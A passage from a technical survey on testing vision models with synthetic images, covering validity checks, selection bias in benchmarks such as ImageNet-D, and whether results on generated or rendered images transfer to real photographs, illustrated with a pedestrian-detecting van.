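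Two problems remain. If s is too large, the effect hides the object or turns it into something else. The additional weights also learn whatever tends to accompany snow in the generator's training data, which might include mountains and conifers. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended condition.

### Editing an image by instruction

An editing model changes an existing image according to an instruction, such as "make the car ahead green and leave everything else as it is". The original supplies the layout, camera angle and label for the edited image, and the two form a pair. This works only if the edit leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. An instruction to turn day into night might also light up the shop windows or remove a pedestrian.

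Mozumder and colleagues want edits in SeFaR to change only the intended feature, produce varied versions of it, and look realistic for the dataset. They use the editing model Qwen-Image-Edit and give it a second prompt that lists unwanted changes. Such prompts reduce side effects but do not rule them out.

A useful control is to instruct the editing model to change nothing. The model still has to reproduce the whole image, and it may alter fine detail. If the van's detector finds a pedestrian in the original but misses her in this copy, the editing model has caused the miss. Testers can roughly estimate how much the intended change contributes to failures by subtracting the failure rate on these copies from the rate on real edits.

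### Checking the images

The obvious way to check the images is to ask people. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports a study with 364 participants in which two people judged each image. The researchers avoided a common automatic check that compares generated images with the training data. Such a check can show whether an image looks normal for the dataset but not whether its label is still correct, so an ordinary picture of a bus would pass even if it were labelled "lorry".

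Human reviewers make mistakes too. Somebody who knows that an image should show a pedestrian may see one in a dark smear, so reviewers should say what they see before they learn the label. Reviewers also cannot see fine pixel changes that may affect a network.

The van's makers should review a random sample of all their images as well as the failures. Reviewing only the failures is less work, because there are fewer of them, but it removes invalid failures and leaves invalid successes in place. For example, if the generator drew a yellow raincoat instead of dark clothing and the detector found the person, nobody would look at the image again, and it would count as a success for dark clothing. If the makers find no fault in a random sample of 300 images, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the whole set are faulty.

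For larger sets, testers use a separate classifier or filter to check the images. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) measures how well such a checker agrees with people. Accepting images that people reject usually adds false failures to the test, while rejecting images that people accept tends to remove the hard cases.

Dünkel and colleagues found the second error when they compared two automatic filters with human labels. One used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. This filter removed 90% of the images that no longer showed their class, but also 36% of the valid ones. The other used four scores, two comparing the image with a caption and two comparing it with the unaltered original, and removed an image if at least two of them flagged it. It removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the valid ones.

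If 100 of 1,000 images were bad, the CLIP filter would discard 324 good images and the combined filter 108. The choice of filter also changed the test result. With the combined filter, a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped by about as much as it did on images that people had checked. The CLIP filter understated the drop because it had removed many hard images, and with no filter the measured accuracy was far too low.

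Testers can also ask a vision-language model questions such as "Is there a pedestrian in this image?" They can ask about any feature without training a new classifier, but they need to know whether the model can answer that type of question. Using a third dataset, PUG: SPAR, the Meta researchers showed ten vision-language models pictures of two animals, each with two captions that differed only in which animal was on the left. The models chose the correct caption 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, testers who rely on such a model to confirm that a car is in the left lane should first try it on images where they know the answer, including some where the answer is no.

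A checker does the most harm when it makes the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose the van's makers have 1,000 valid images and the detector misses the pedestrian in 100 of them, a miss rate of 10%. Their checker wrongly rejects 50 of the 1,000 images. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, about 5 of the 50 will be misses, and the measured rate will still be about 10% (95/950). If the checker, like the detector, fails on dark clothing at night, all 50 may be misses. The test then loses half of the failures it was meant to find, and the measured rate drops to 5.3% (50/950).

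Dünkel and colleagues wanted to test classifiers trained on ImageNet, so they used no filter trained on it. This helps but may not be enough. In their results, CLIP still rejected many images that the ResNet-50 found hard, even though the two models had different training data. Some images are difficult for almost any network, so it is worth having people look at the images the checker rejects as well as a sample of those it accepts.

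None of these checks on single images establishes the second requirement. To establish it, a reviewer or a vision-language model has to compare the two images in a pair and list every difference. A designed experiment can also detect statistically that two factors tend to change together.

### ImageNet-D and the effect of selecting failures

CLIP correctly labelled 94% to 96% of the images of backpacks in wheat fields that Zhang, Pan and colleagues generated, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. The synthetic images were too easy to be a demanding test. This may be because Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder from the same family as CLIP, and so tends to produce objects that CLIP recognises.

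The researchers then kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet50 all got wrong. Graduate students reviewed the remaining images, and then 679 crowd workers checked them. The workers accepted an image if they could recognise the intended object in it or if the object shown could serve the same purpose. The final set had 4,835 images.

Human review is essential after this kind of selection because the selection concentrates faulty images. Suppose the van's makers generate 10,000 images meant to show pedestrians, but 200 of them contain none. Every model will find nobody in those 200 and be marked wrong, so all 200 will be selected. If 1% of the valid images also fool all the models, that adds 98. About two-thirds of the 298 selected images are then faulty, compared with 2% of the original set.

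Even with perfect review, the accuracy on such a set is not an estimate of how well a model copes with unusual backgrounds. The four selecting models would score 0% by construction. Other models also scored low:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs selected in the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 67.7% | 12.6% | – |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
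| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The last column is from a control experiment that applied the same selection to real photographs. Accuracy fell even further, so selection alone can produce a drop this large. The researchers interpret the result as evidence that synthetic failures carry over to new models about as well as natural ones do. Both interpretations can be true. The set is useful for finding weaknesses that many models share, but not for measuring how common those weaknesses are.

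The scores for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two vision-language models, also need careful interpretation because the researchers asked the models to choose between the correct object and one wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on average, and LLaVA did no better than that on ImageNet-D.

CNS-Bench, which followed in 2025, keeps every image that passes its filter, whether or not models fail on it. It has 192,168 images, with equal numbers at each severity. A user study found that about 1% of them did not show their class. Accuracy on this set estimates how often a model correctly classifies the generator's images at a given severity, though the estimate leaves out valid images that the filter removed.

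### From a requirement to the cause of a failure

SeFaR also counts every edit, whether or not the model fails on it. It splits each requirement into a precondition (a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane) and a postcondition (the car does not accelerate). An edited image x′ reveals a violation if

pre(x′) is true and post(N(x′)) is false,

where N is the model under test. The procedure then runs as follows:

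1. The testers collect 100 images that satisfy the precondition and on which the model behaves correctly.
2. They choose a general feature from the top of a feature tree, such as "vehicle in front" or "background". The editing model changes it ten times in each image, which gives 1,000 tests.
3. They run the model and collect the edits that violate the postcondition.
4. A vision-language model compares each failing image with its original and describes the differences. It looks first for features in the tree and then for any others. Software groups descriptions with the same meaning, such as "blue" and "Dark Blue", and the largest groups become suspects.
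5. The testers go back to the original images and change only a suspected feature. They drop features that cause no failures and go deeper into the tree for those that do, until they reach the end of the branches or run out of budget.

The fifth step is necessary because the fourth covers only failures. If the editing model often paints cars blue, blue will be common among the failing images even if it doesn't cause them to fail. In the example of the vehicle ahead, blue accounted for 69% of the image pairs. When Mozumder and colleagues then changed only the colour, blue, the most common difference, led to failures in 11.3% of tests, while green led to failures in 39.7%.

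They tried the method on three datasets. For the first two, they made the starting images with generators they had adapted to each requirement. For the third, which shows Mars, they started from photographs.

| Dataset | Model under test | Edits that kept the precondition |
|---|---|---|
| SGSM, driving in the CARLA simulator | network that outputs steering and acceleration | 91.3% |
| RRAV, an experimental NASA rover on a campus | detector for traffic cones and pedestrians | 95.5% |
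| AI4Mars, photographs from Mars rovers | segmentation network that marks big rocks | 99.7% |

Overall, 93.4% of the edits kept the precondition. For the first two datasets, separate classifiers made this judgment, and their own errors affect the figures. On SGSM they were right 94.5% of the time on average. If that applies equally to valid and invalid images, a true share p gives a measured share of

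0.945p + 0.055(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 0.913 gives p = 0.964, so the true share may be about 96%. The worst case was edits to the density of trees in a scene with a green light. The classifiers accepted only 71.4% of these images, but the ones the researchers inspected still met the precondition, which fits the higher estimate. The correction assumes that the classifiers are as accurate on edited images as on ordinary ones, which may not be true.

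A vision-language model checked whether the Mars images met the precondition, answering yes or no. The 99.7% figure is reassuring only if the model also reliably answers no when an image contains no big rocks.

On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. This average excludes several pairs of requirement and feature that had no failures in the first round, so the rate over everything tested would be lower. Some of the failures may also be due to invalid edits. If the 6.6% of edits that apparently broke the precondition were all counted as failures, genuine failures would fall to roughly 10% of tests.

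Replacing the whole background had by far the largest effect. The driving model then failed 90.3% of tests of the requirement that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left unless it is in an intersection. Among narrower edits, changing the lighting led to failures in 29.1% of tests for the same requirement, and changing a traffic-light pole did so in 26.7%. Changing both led to failures in 51.3%, slightly more than the 48% (1 − 0.709 × 0.733) expected if the two changes caused failures independently. Mozumder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combined changes amplify the weakness. Another combined change, a green truck, caused fewer failures (25.5%) than the change to green alone.

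The researchers inspected samples from another requirement with many background failures and found that the precondition still held, so invalid labels are unlikely to explain most of the failures. This check does not show whether the second validity requirement was met. The driving model had learned from simulator images, and a new background from the editing model may look more like a photograph. The driving model might therefore be reacting to the change of style as well as to the new buildings and trees. Testing it on a copy that the editing model reproduced without any intended change would help separate the two effects.

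On Mars, dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none. The available data contained no dust storms, so a test on existing photographs could not have found this weakness.

### Domains with few images

Despite the Mars result, current generators do not handle every unusual subject well. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) found serious problems with generated images of injuries. They were developing a robot to assess casualties after a disaster and had 362 usable images of actors and manikins with simulated wounds. They used several kinds of generator to enlarge the training set to 2,000 images per class. None consistently beat AugMix, a method that only applies simple transformations to existing images.

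The experiment was about training, but the reasons for its poor results also matter for testing. A GAN partly reproduced its training images, and a copied image adds nothing to a test. Other generators produced bodies with inconsistent anatomy, which violates the first validity requirement. The images also tended to show clean wounds in good light from a convenient angle, without the dirt and shadow of a real disaster. This third problem is harder to spot because the images look convincing.

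To measure this, the researchers picked about 50 good synthetic images from each of several generators and gave them to classifiers trained on real images. Recall was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real images. A hospital that tested its model on such images would get a score that was too high, even though every label was correct. The researchers chose the images for visual coherence, which may have favoured ones that were easy to classify. Checking validity by eye selects images in much the same way, so careful review could inflate scores further.

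The generators still did worse than AugMix with more data, when the researchers repeated the training experiment on photographs of welds, starting with 500 real images per class. AugMix reached an average recall of 80.5% across good and defective welds, while the generators reached between 75.4% and 77.8%. Tests in two domains with standard settings are not enough to conclude that generators are unsuitable for every specialised field, and better tuning might help.

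Rendering avoids some of these problems because engineers decide what varies, but someone has to model dirt, blood and torn clothing convincingly. The remaining option is to stage real scenes. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues got 8 to 16 usable images from about four hours of work with make-up and manikins. At that rate, 100 test images would take 25 to 50 hours.

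## Whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones

Suppose every image in the van's test is valid and the detector finds 93% of the pedestrians. The makers still need the third premise, that results transfer to real images. Transfer is the extent to which a result on synthetic images holds on corresponding real ones. It can fail even when every image matches its description, because rendered skin, asphalt or fog may differ from the real thing in ways that people overlook but that affect a network. The differences between synthetic and real images that can change the model's behaviour are called the domain gap.

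### Four claims about transfer

"The results transfer" can mean four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The ranking of models transfers. *If detector A beats detector B on synthetic images, it also does so on real ones.*
2. The ranking of conditions transfers. *If synthetic fog is harder for the detector than synthetic rain, real fog is harder for it than real rain.*
3. The score itself transfers. *A recall of 80% on synthetic pedestrians in fog means about 80% on real ones.*
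4. Individual failures transfer. *If the detector misses a pedestrian in a synthetic scene, it would also miss her in a photograph of that scene.*

A reliable ranking of models is enough for choosing between two detectors, and a reliable ranking of conditions is enough for deciding what to improve first. Developers can apply a pass mark only if the score on synthetic images is close to the score on real ones. A particular missed pedestrian is useful to them if the detector would also miss that pedestrian in a real image of the same scene.

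The ranking of models is the easiest result to get right because all the models are tested on the same images. If the synthetic fog is too thick, every detector does worse, but their order may stay the same. The results will still overstate the difficulty of fog relative to rain.

Researchers often measure agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Suppose the van's detector gets these results:

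| Condition | Real recall | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dusk | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Night | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The correlation is perfect, but every synthetic value is 0.2 too low. If the pass mark is 0.75, the detector passes on real images by day and at dusk but fails every synthetic test. If the two columns were swapped, it would pass two synthetic tests and fail every real one. The makers could correct a constant error by adding or subtracting 0.2, but they would need real images to measure the error and check that it is constant.

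A detector can score the same on real and synthetic images but miss different objects in each. If it misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in photographs and 10 of 100 in synthetic copies of the same scenes, its recall is 90% on both, whether it missed the same ten people or a different ten each time.

### Photographs and their synthetic copies

To compare individual failures, testers can pair each synthetic image with a real one that shows the same scene. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) built such pairs from Cityscapes in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*. They fed the dataset's label maps to vid2vid, a GAN that turns sequences of label maps into video, so each photograph got a synthetic copy with the same layout and the same correct labels. They then ran the same segmentation network, trained on Cityscapes photographs, on both versions.

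They did this with two sets of images. Set A contained 500 photographs with detailed label maps, but the photographs had many gaps in time, and Vid2vid works best on continuous video. They therefore also built set B from 15,000 photographs in more continuous sequences, with label maps from a stronger segmentation network.

The researchers computed the mIoU of the real and synthetic versions of each image. The correlation between the two scores was 0.40 in set A and 0.46 in set B. Squaring these values shows that a linear fit on one score explains only 16% and 21% of the variation in the other. For cars and for people, the IoU for the class alone had a correlation of about 0.7, so a linear fit explains about half of the variation. The correlation was fairly low for the sky, but this doesn't necessarily mean that transfer failed. The network segmented the sky well in both versions, and scores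 that are nearly all close to the maximum leave little variation to correlate.

Some of the agreement may come from the layout that the real and synthetic images share. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels in both, so it is hard to segment regardless of how the network responds to synthetic clothing. The label map doesn't specify clothing or weather, so these correlations are weak evidence about those factors, which interest the van's makers most.

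Another weakness of Set B is that its label maps came from a network closely related to the model under test. When both make the same mistake on a photograph, the model's mistake counts as correct.

Rosenzweig and colleagues also compared the kinds of error by calculating how often the network confused each class with each of the others. For example, it mistook pavement for road and for buildings. In set B, these patterns were similar for large classes such as road, pavement and sky, but not for every class.

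Finally, they tested whether a program could tell from the network's output alone whether the network had seen a real image or its synthetic copy. For every region in the output, they computed 35 measures, such as its size and how uncertain the network was along its edge. A rule learner, which searches for simple if-then rules, could usually tell real from synthetic using these measures. It did even better on regions that the network had got entirely wrong. The differences were smaller in set B, where the copies looked more realistic, and in set A they were mostly at the edges of regions.

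The rule learner's success did not depend on how far apart the real and synthetic IoU were. The network can therefore reach the same score in both versions while behaving differently, which counts against the claim that individual failures transfer exactly. But the rules may pick up differences that have no practical effect, since slightly more uncertainty along the edge of a pedestrian need not change whether the van brakes. (Whether the network relies on the same evidence in both versions is a separate question.)

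### From real layouts to simulated ones

Copies of photographs contain no new situations. In the second stage of their method, Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore took label maps from the CARLA simulator, discarded CARLA's own images and had vid2vid draw new ones from the maps. A tester could use this to place a child in the road. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Results on synthetic copies of photographs agree with results on the photographs.
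2. Simulated label maps resemble real label maps much more closely than simulated images resemble photographs.
3. The same generator therefore produces similar images from both kinds of map.
4. Results on the new images therefore transfer about as well as results on the copies.

The second step is an assumption. It's plausible for ordinary streets, because a label map contains no textures or lighting that a simulator could get wrong. The assumption is least safe for unusual layouts, which are the main reason for using a simulator. If vid2vid has rarely seen a child running into the road, it may draw the scene badly. In one of the published examples, it drew an artefact that looks almost like a stop sign.

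Rosenzweig and colleagues generated 100 random scenes of about 140 images each. The network's mIoU on these scenes was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the copies in set A, and it varied between scenes. The score may have been lower because the layouts were harder or because the images were worse, and we can't tell which from the score alone. They left the search for weaknesses to future work.

### Ranking models in fog, snow and darkness

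A later paper, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023), replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and tested 40 networks instead of one, all trained only on Cityscapes. The researchers trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion to make it follow Cityscapes label maps, then added phrases such as "in snow" or "in night" to the prompts. They gave the generator no extra training on driving scenes in these conditions. For comparison, they used real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night from one dataset and of Indian roads from another.

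The table shows the correlation between mIoU on synthetic images and mIoU on real ones across the 40 networks. SDXL is a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

| Condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Other generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 (GAN) |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 (GAN) |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 (GAN) |
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.82 (fog simulator) |
| India | 0.71 | 0.93 | – |

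A simpler way to guess which network will do best in fog is to compare scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. Those scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the real results in fog, so images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not improve the prediction. Adding a standard artificial fog effect to the photographs lowered the correlation to 0.70. At night, the correlation for the synthetic images was more than twice that for ordinary photographs, which puts the latter below about 0.43.

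If both sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that synthetic images put two randomly chosen networks in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If r = 0.85, the better of two networks on synthetic images has about an 82% chance of also being better on real ones. If r = 0.43, the chance is about 64%. Guessing would give 50%. The 40 networks range from a small one for mobile devices to large transformers, so a buyer choosing between two similar networks would be wrong more often.

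This is good evidence that model rankings transfer. The correlations don't test the other three claims, because each correlation compares networks within a single condition. The real photographs also show different streets from the synthetic images, so a difference in mIoU could come from the streets as well as the domain gap.

The results were much less consistent for single classes. For people, the correlation ranged from 0.52 in rain to 0.86 in India. For riders, such as cyclists, it was only 0.27 in fog and 0.16 in India, and for bicycles in India it was −0.16. Loiseau and colleagues point out that bicycles are rare in the Indian data, and a score from few examples is noisy. Still, these images would be a poor guide for choosing a network to detect cyclists in fog.

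The same researchers also tested the networks on objects they had never learned, such as armchairs and zebras. They used Stable Diffusion to add these objects to street photographs and measured how well each network's uncertainty distinguished them. On 656 images picked by hand for realism, correlations with results on real unfamiliar objects were around 0.8. The correlations were somewhat lower on all 23,040 generated images. As a control, the researchers added cars by the same method. The networks responded to these much as they did to real cars, so being synthetic did not by itself make an object look unfamiliar. The BRAVO benchmark, which tests the reliability of segmentation networks, has since adopted these synthetic images.

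Loiseau and colleagues recommend using generated images to weed out weak models before testing the rest on real images. For this to work, models only need to rank in the same order on both kinds of images.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

Another way to make pairs is to start with the synthetic image and build the real scene to match. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) present *3DB*, a tool that renders 3D objects in chosen poses and surroundings and records where a vision model fails. To check the tool, they prepared a studio room, a 3D model of that room, and real objects with matching 3D models. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs.

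For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then photographed the real object in the same position, using a phone app to line up the camera with the rendering. For 85% of the scenes, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to render.

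This is some of the most direct evidence that individual failures can transfer. But the sample contained equal numbers of successes and failures, whereas an ordinary test contains mostly successes. Suppose the van's detector fails in 100 of 1,000 rendered scenes, and each result has an 85% chance of being the same in reality. Then 85 of the 100 failures would also be failures in reality, but so would 135 of the 900 successes. The true failure rate would be 22% instead of 10%, and most of the real failures would be in scenes that the detector passed.

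The calculation assumes that successes and failures are equally reliable, which may not be true. Clear successes are probably more reliable than borderline ones. The makers can test the assumption by photographing some of the scenes that the detector passed as well as those it failed.

Leclerc and colleagues chose the failures from scenes their tool found. Failures found by a search may depend more on quirks of the renderer than ordinary failures do, which makes the 85% more encouraging. However, that figure comes from one classifier tested in one indoor room, and it provides no evidence about rendered fog or darkness.

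### Measuring the gap object by object

A detector can find an object in both versions but draw a much worse box around it in one of them. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, measure this with a simple formula:

IPD = average of |IoU on the real object − IoU on its synthetic counterpart|

Unlike a correlation, the IPD reflects a constant shift. If every box fits 0.2 worse in the synthetic version, the IPD is 0.2. Differences in opposite directions also add to the IPD, whereas they would cancel out if testers compared only the two average scores.

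The researchers applied it to a detector for rocks in photographs of artificial lunar terrain. They also had two sets of renderings of the same scenes. One set used Principled, a general-purpose formula for how surfaces reflect light, and the other used Hapke, a formula from planetary science. Shadows in the photographs hid some rocks that were visible in the renderings, so a program first had to match the rocks in the photographs to those in the renderings.

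For a detector trained on photographs, the IPD was 0.23 with the Principled renderings and 0.32 with the Hapke ones, so the general-purpose Principled formula was the better choice for testing this detector. But 0.23 is still a large difference, because a box with an IoU of 0.60 in the rendering could have an IoU of 0.37 in the photograph, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

The gap also depends on the model under test. The IPD between the Principled renderings and the photographs rose from 0.23 to 0.38 when the detector was trained on those renderings instead of photographs. Calling a simulator realistic therefore makes little sense without naming the model it is meant to test. The van's makers should also repeat the comparison after retraining their detector, even if the renderer stays the same.

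This metric builds on an earlier method that doesn't need exact pairs. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, worked with red and green cones that marked a course for a small robot car. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut out a patch of the image around each cone.
2. Find other patches, real and synthetic, in which the labelled boxes have nearly the same size and arrangement.
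3. Compare the detector's IoU values on the real patches with those on the synthetic ones.
4. Record the share of real cones that had at least one similar synthetic cone.

The detector trained on photographs performed almost equally well on real and simulated images of the lab, but the detector trained on simulated images did not.

Comparing groups also avoids a problem with exact pairs. The researchers made simulated datasets that differed only in small random changes to the camera's pose, typically around 1 degree and 1 centimetre. They found larger differences when they compared the images pair by pair than when they compared groups of similar cones. Part of any pairwise difference may therefore come from imperfect alignment rather than from the domain gap. Misalignment could also explain some of the 15% of scenes on which Leclerc and colleagues found disagreement. Testers could estimate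 its effect by photographing the same scene twice with the camera moved slightly and measuring how much the results differ.

The fourth step shows how much of the real data the comparison covers. About half the cones had a counterpart when the researchers compared real and simulated images of the lab. When they compared the lab with a hallway, the share could fall below 20%, and complex arrangements were the most likely to have no match. Elmquist and colleagues say they cannot make a good estimate for cones without a counterpart.

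### High scores on synthetic images, low scores on real ones

Better-looking images do not always bring synthetic and real results closer together. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained classifiers entirely on generated images of 200 ImageNet classes. They tested each classifier on new images from its own generator and on real photographs:

| Source of training images | Accuracy on new images from that generator | Accuracy on photographs |
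|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% |

Of the 13 classifiers trained on generated images, the three with the highest scores on synthetic images had the three lowest scores on real images. The prompts for the generated images contained only the class name. Newer generators tend to turn such prompts into images of a clearly visible object centred against a plain or blurred background. A classifier can easily learn these images without learning to handle the variety of real photographs. More detailed prompts, taken from descriptions of real photographs, reduced the problem.

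The van's detector learned from photographs, so the table doesn't apply to it directly. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on photographs and found that they handled generated images comparatively well. Synthetic images may be too easy for such a model, as the unselected images for ImageNet-D were for CLIP. If the makers add generated images to the training data, new images from the same generator will no longer give a fair test.

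Theory shows how bad the mismatch can get. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, consider a generator whose images never coincide with real ones. In that case, some function can separate the two kinds of image perfectly. One could then build a classifier that works as follows:

- If the image is synthetic, give the correct answer.
- If the image is real, give the wrong answer.

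A classifier that can tell synthetic images from real ones could label every synthetic image correctly and every real one incorrectly. A test that uses only synthetic images can't distinguish it from a good classifier, however many images it uses. Making the synthetic images more realistic doesn't help as long as the classifier can still detect a difference.

The researchers tested whether a classifier could do well on synthetic images and still fail on real ones. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had a vision-language model describe each one, and passed the descriptions to four modern generators. A network could tell the 32,200 resulting images from photographs almost perfectly. They then trained a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. In the most extreme case, the classifier mislabeled 0.5% of synthetic images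 and 99.25% of real ones.

Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, so they also trained 90 ordinary networks of many designs on the synthetic images. Networks with lower error on synthetic images usually had lower error on real ones too. For images from Qwen-Image, the relationship explained 92% of the variation, the highest figure for any of the four generators.

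This result can be consistent with the 9.9% in the table above, which also involved Qwen-Image. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared classifiers trained on images from different generators, while Odunlami and colleagues compared different network designs trained on images from the same generator, and used detailed descriptions of real photographs as prompts. Two errors can also be closely related but very different in size, so real errors could still be much higher throughout.

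Stronger assumptions can give a mathematical guarantee. For example, suppose the generator covers every kind of real image, and no kind is more than C times as common among real images as in the synthetic set. If the labels also follow the same rule in both sets, the real error rate is at most C times the synthetic one. Testers can hardly verify such coverage, though.

The other option is to assume that neither the network's output nor the true answer changes abruptly between similar images. Each synthetic image that the network classifies correctly then gives a guarantee for all images within a certain distance of it. This distance is larger when the network is more confident and when its output changes more slowly. The network's error on real images can exceed the lowest achievable error by at most the share of real images that none of these guarantees cover. For the van, a rare scene unlike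 anything in the test would therefore have no guarantee.

### The gap in driving tests

The van's makers ultimately want it to brake in time, which depends on more than the detector's accuracy on single images. In a full driving simulation, each action changes what the camera sees next. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may not matter if the detector finds her in the next, but several misses in a row may cause a collision.

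In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. They describe two ways this difference can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier than reality hides failures that would happen on the road, which creates false confidence. Misleading artefacts in a simulator cause false alarms, so engineers waste time on failures that would never happen. The survey also cites studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

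Of the 235 studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, other road users or sensor images more realistic. Nearly all (94%) reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor images and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Without measures from several groups, it's hard to know whether more realistic images lead to more accurate test verdicts. Even studies with such measures don't necessarily show that the added realism caused the improvement in accuracy. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore warn that reducing a visual difference does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would agree.

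### Conditions with no real images to compare

Researchers most need synthetic images for conditions that they cannot easily photograph, but in those conditions they also cannot check whether results on synthetic images predict results on real ones. A check on ordinary images does not show that the results transfer in those conditions too.

That would be risky. Suppose the van's renderer, like the one for the traffic signs, doesn't simulate retroreflective material. The makers photograph 1,000 pedestrians by day, some of them in reflective vests, and render a copy of each scene. The real and synthetic results agree closely because the missing effect makes almost no difference by day. At night, a real vest shines in the headlights, but a rendered one stays dull. The detector might miss rendered pedestrians whom it would find in reality, so the test would overstate its failures. It might also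 mistake a real shining vest for a lamp, and tests on rendered images would miss that failure. The daytime comparison could not reveal either problem, however many images it included.

The results of Loiseau and colleagues also show that synthetic results predict real ones better in some conditions than in others, and that the order of the conditions can depend on the generator. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlation was 0.85 at night but 0.71 for India. With SDXL, it was 0.84 at night and 0.93 for India. A tester could not have predicted either result for India from the night images alone.

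The makers can get indirect evidence by treating a common condition as if it were rare. They could set aside their photographs of snow, use the other conditions to estimate how far synthetic recall differs from real recall, and predict the real recall in snow. Then they would check the prediction against the photographs and do the same for fog and rain. If the predictions are off by up to 0.1, the makers should expect an error of at least that size in a condition they have never photographed. The error could well be larger, because all the tested conditions are common enough to photograph.

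Staging a small number of scenes provides more direct evidence. The makers could put people in reflective vests on a closed track at night, photograph 30 varied scenes and render the same 30. If the detector gives the same result on both versions of every scene, they can be 95% confident that its results would differ in fewer than about 10% of such scenes. That bound is too loose to support a claim of 99% recall, but the test would probably expose a fault as large as the missing reflections.

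Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Loiseau and colleagues generated images of flooded streets and burning buildings, and a stronger network produced visibly better results on them than two weaker ones. They had no photographs of these conditions to confirm the ranking. If the van's detector misses pedestrians in a generated flood, the makers have a reason to keep the van out of floods until they know more. But they can't infer its recall in a real flood from a perfect result on generated images.

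## Whether the model relies on the same evidence in both

Suppose the van's detector draws the same box around a pedestrian in a photograph and in its rendered copy. It may be responding to her legs in the photograph and to an unnaturally sharp outline in the rendering. If the makers then add fog, which softens outlines, the detector may miss the rendered pedestrian even though it would still find the real one. So equal outputs on matched pairs are weak evidence of how the detector behaves in conditions for which the makers have no pairs. They would be stronger evidence if the makers also knew that the detector used the same parts of the image in both versions.

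### Four kinds of fidelity

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define four ways in which a synthetic image can be faithful to reality. The simplest, input fidelity, holds for a synthetic image x_s if some real image x_r fits the same description and

D(x_s, x_r) ≤ ε,

where D measures the distance between pixel values and ε is a tolerance. Output fidelity applies the same condition to the model's outputs, and feature fidelity applies it to the values inside chosen layers of the network. Safety-aware fidelity requires only that the two outputs agree on the objects that matter for safety. An image can have any one of these without having all the others:

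| Kind of fidelity | Example that has it | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The rendering differs from the photograph by invisible pixel changes, but the detector finds the pedestrian only in the photograph. | Output fidelity |
| Output | The detector draws the same box in both images, although the pedestrian's coat is black in one and yellow in the other. | Input fidelity |
| Feature | The features are almost equal, but the small difference pushes the detector's confidence below its threshold in one image. | Output fidelity |
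| Safety-aware | At low speed, the detector misses a pedestrian 200 metres away in the rendering only. | Output fidelity |

Safety-aware fidelity also holds when the detector misses the same nearby pedestrian in both images, because the synthetic test then reveals a real danger.

If a synthetic image matches a real one within a set pixel tolerance, the model's outputs for the two are guaranteed to match only if no pixel change that small can move the output beyond its own tolerance. Adversarial examples show that a tiny change can do this, so photorealism alone guarantees little.

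The definitions require only one real image on which the model behaves as it does on the synthetic one. If the detector misses a synthetic pedestrian and also misses one of 100 real pedestrians who fit the same description, the synthetic miss counts as faithful, even though the detector found the other 99. Comparing fixed pairs of real and synthetic images avoids this problem.

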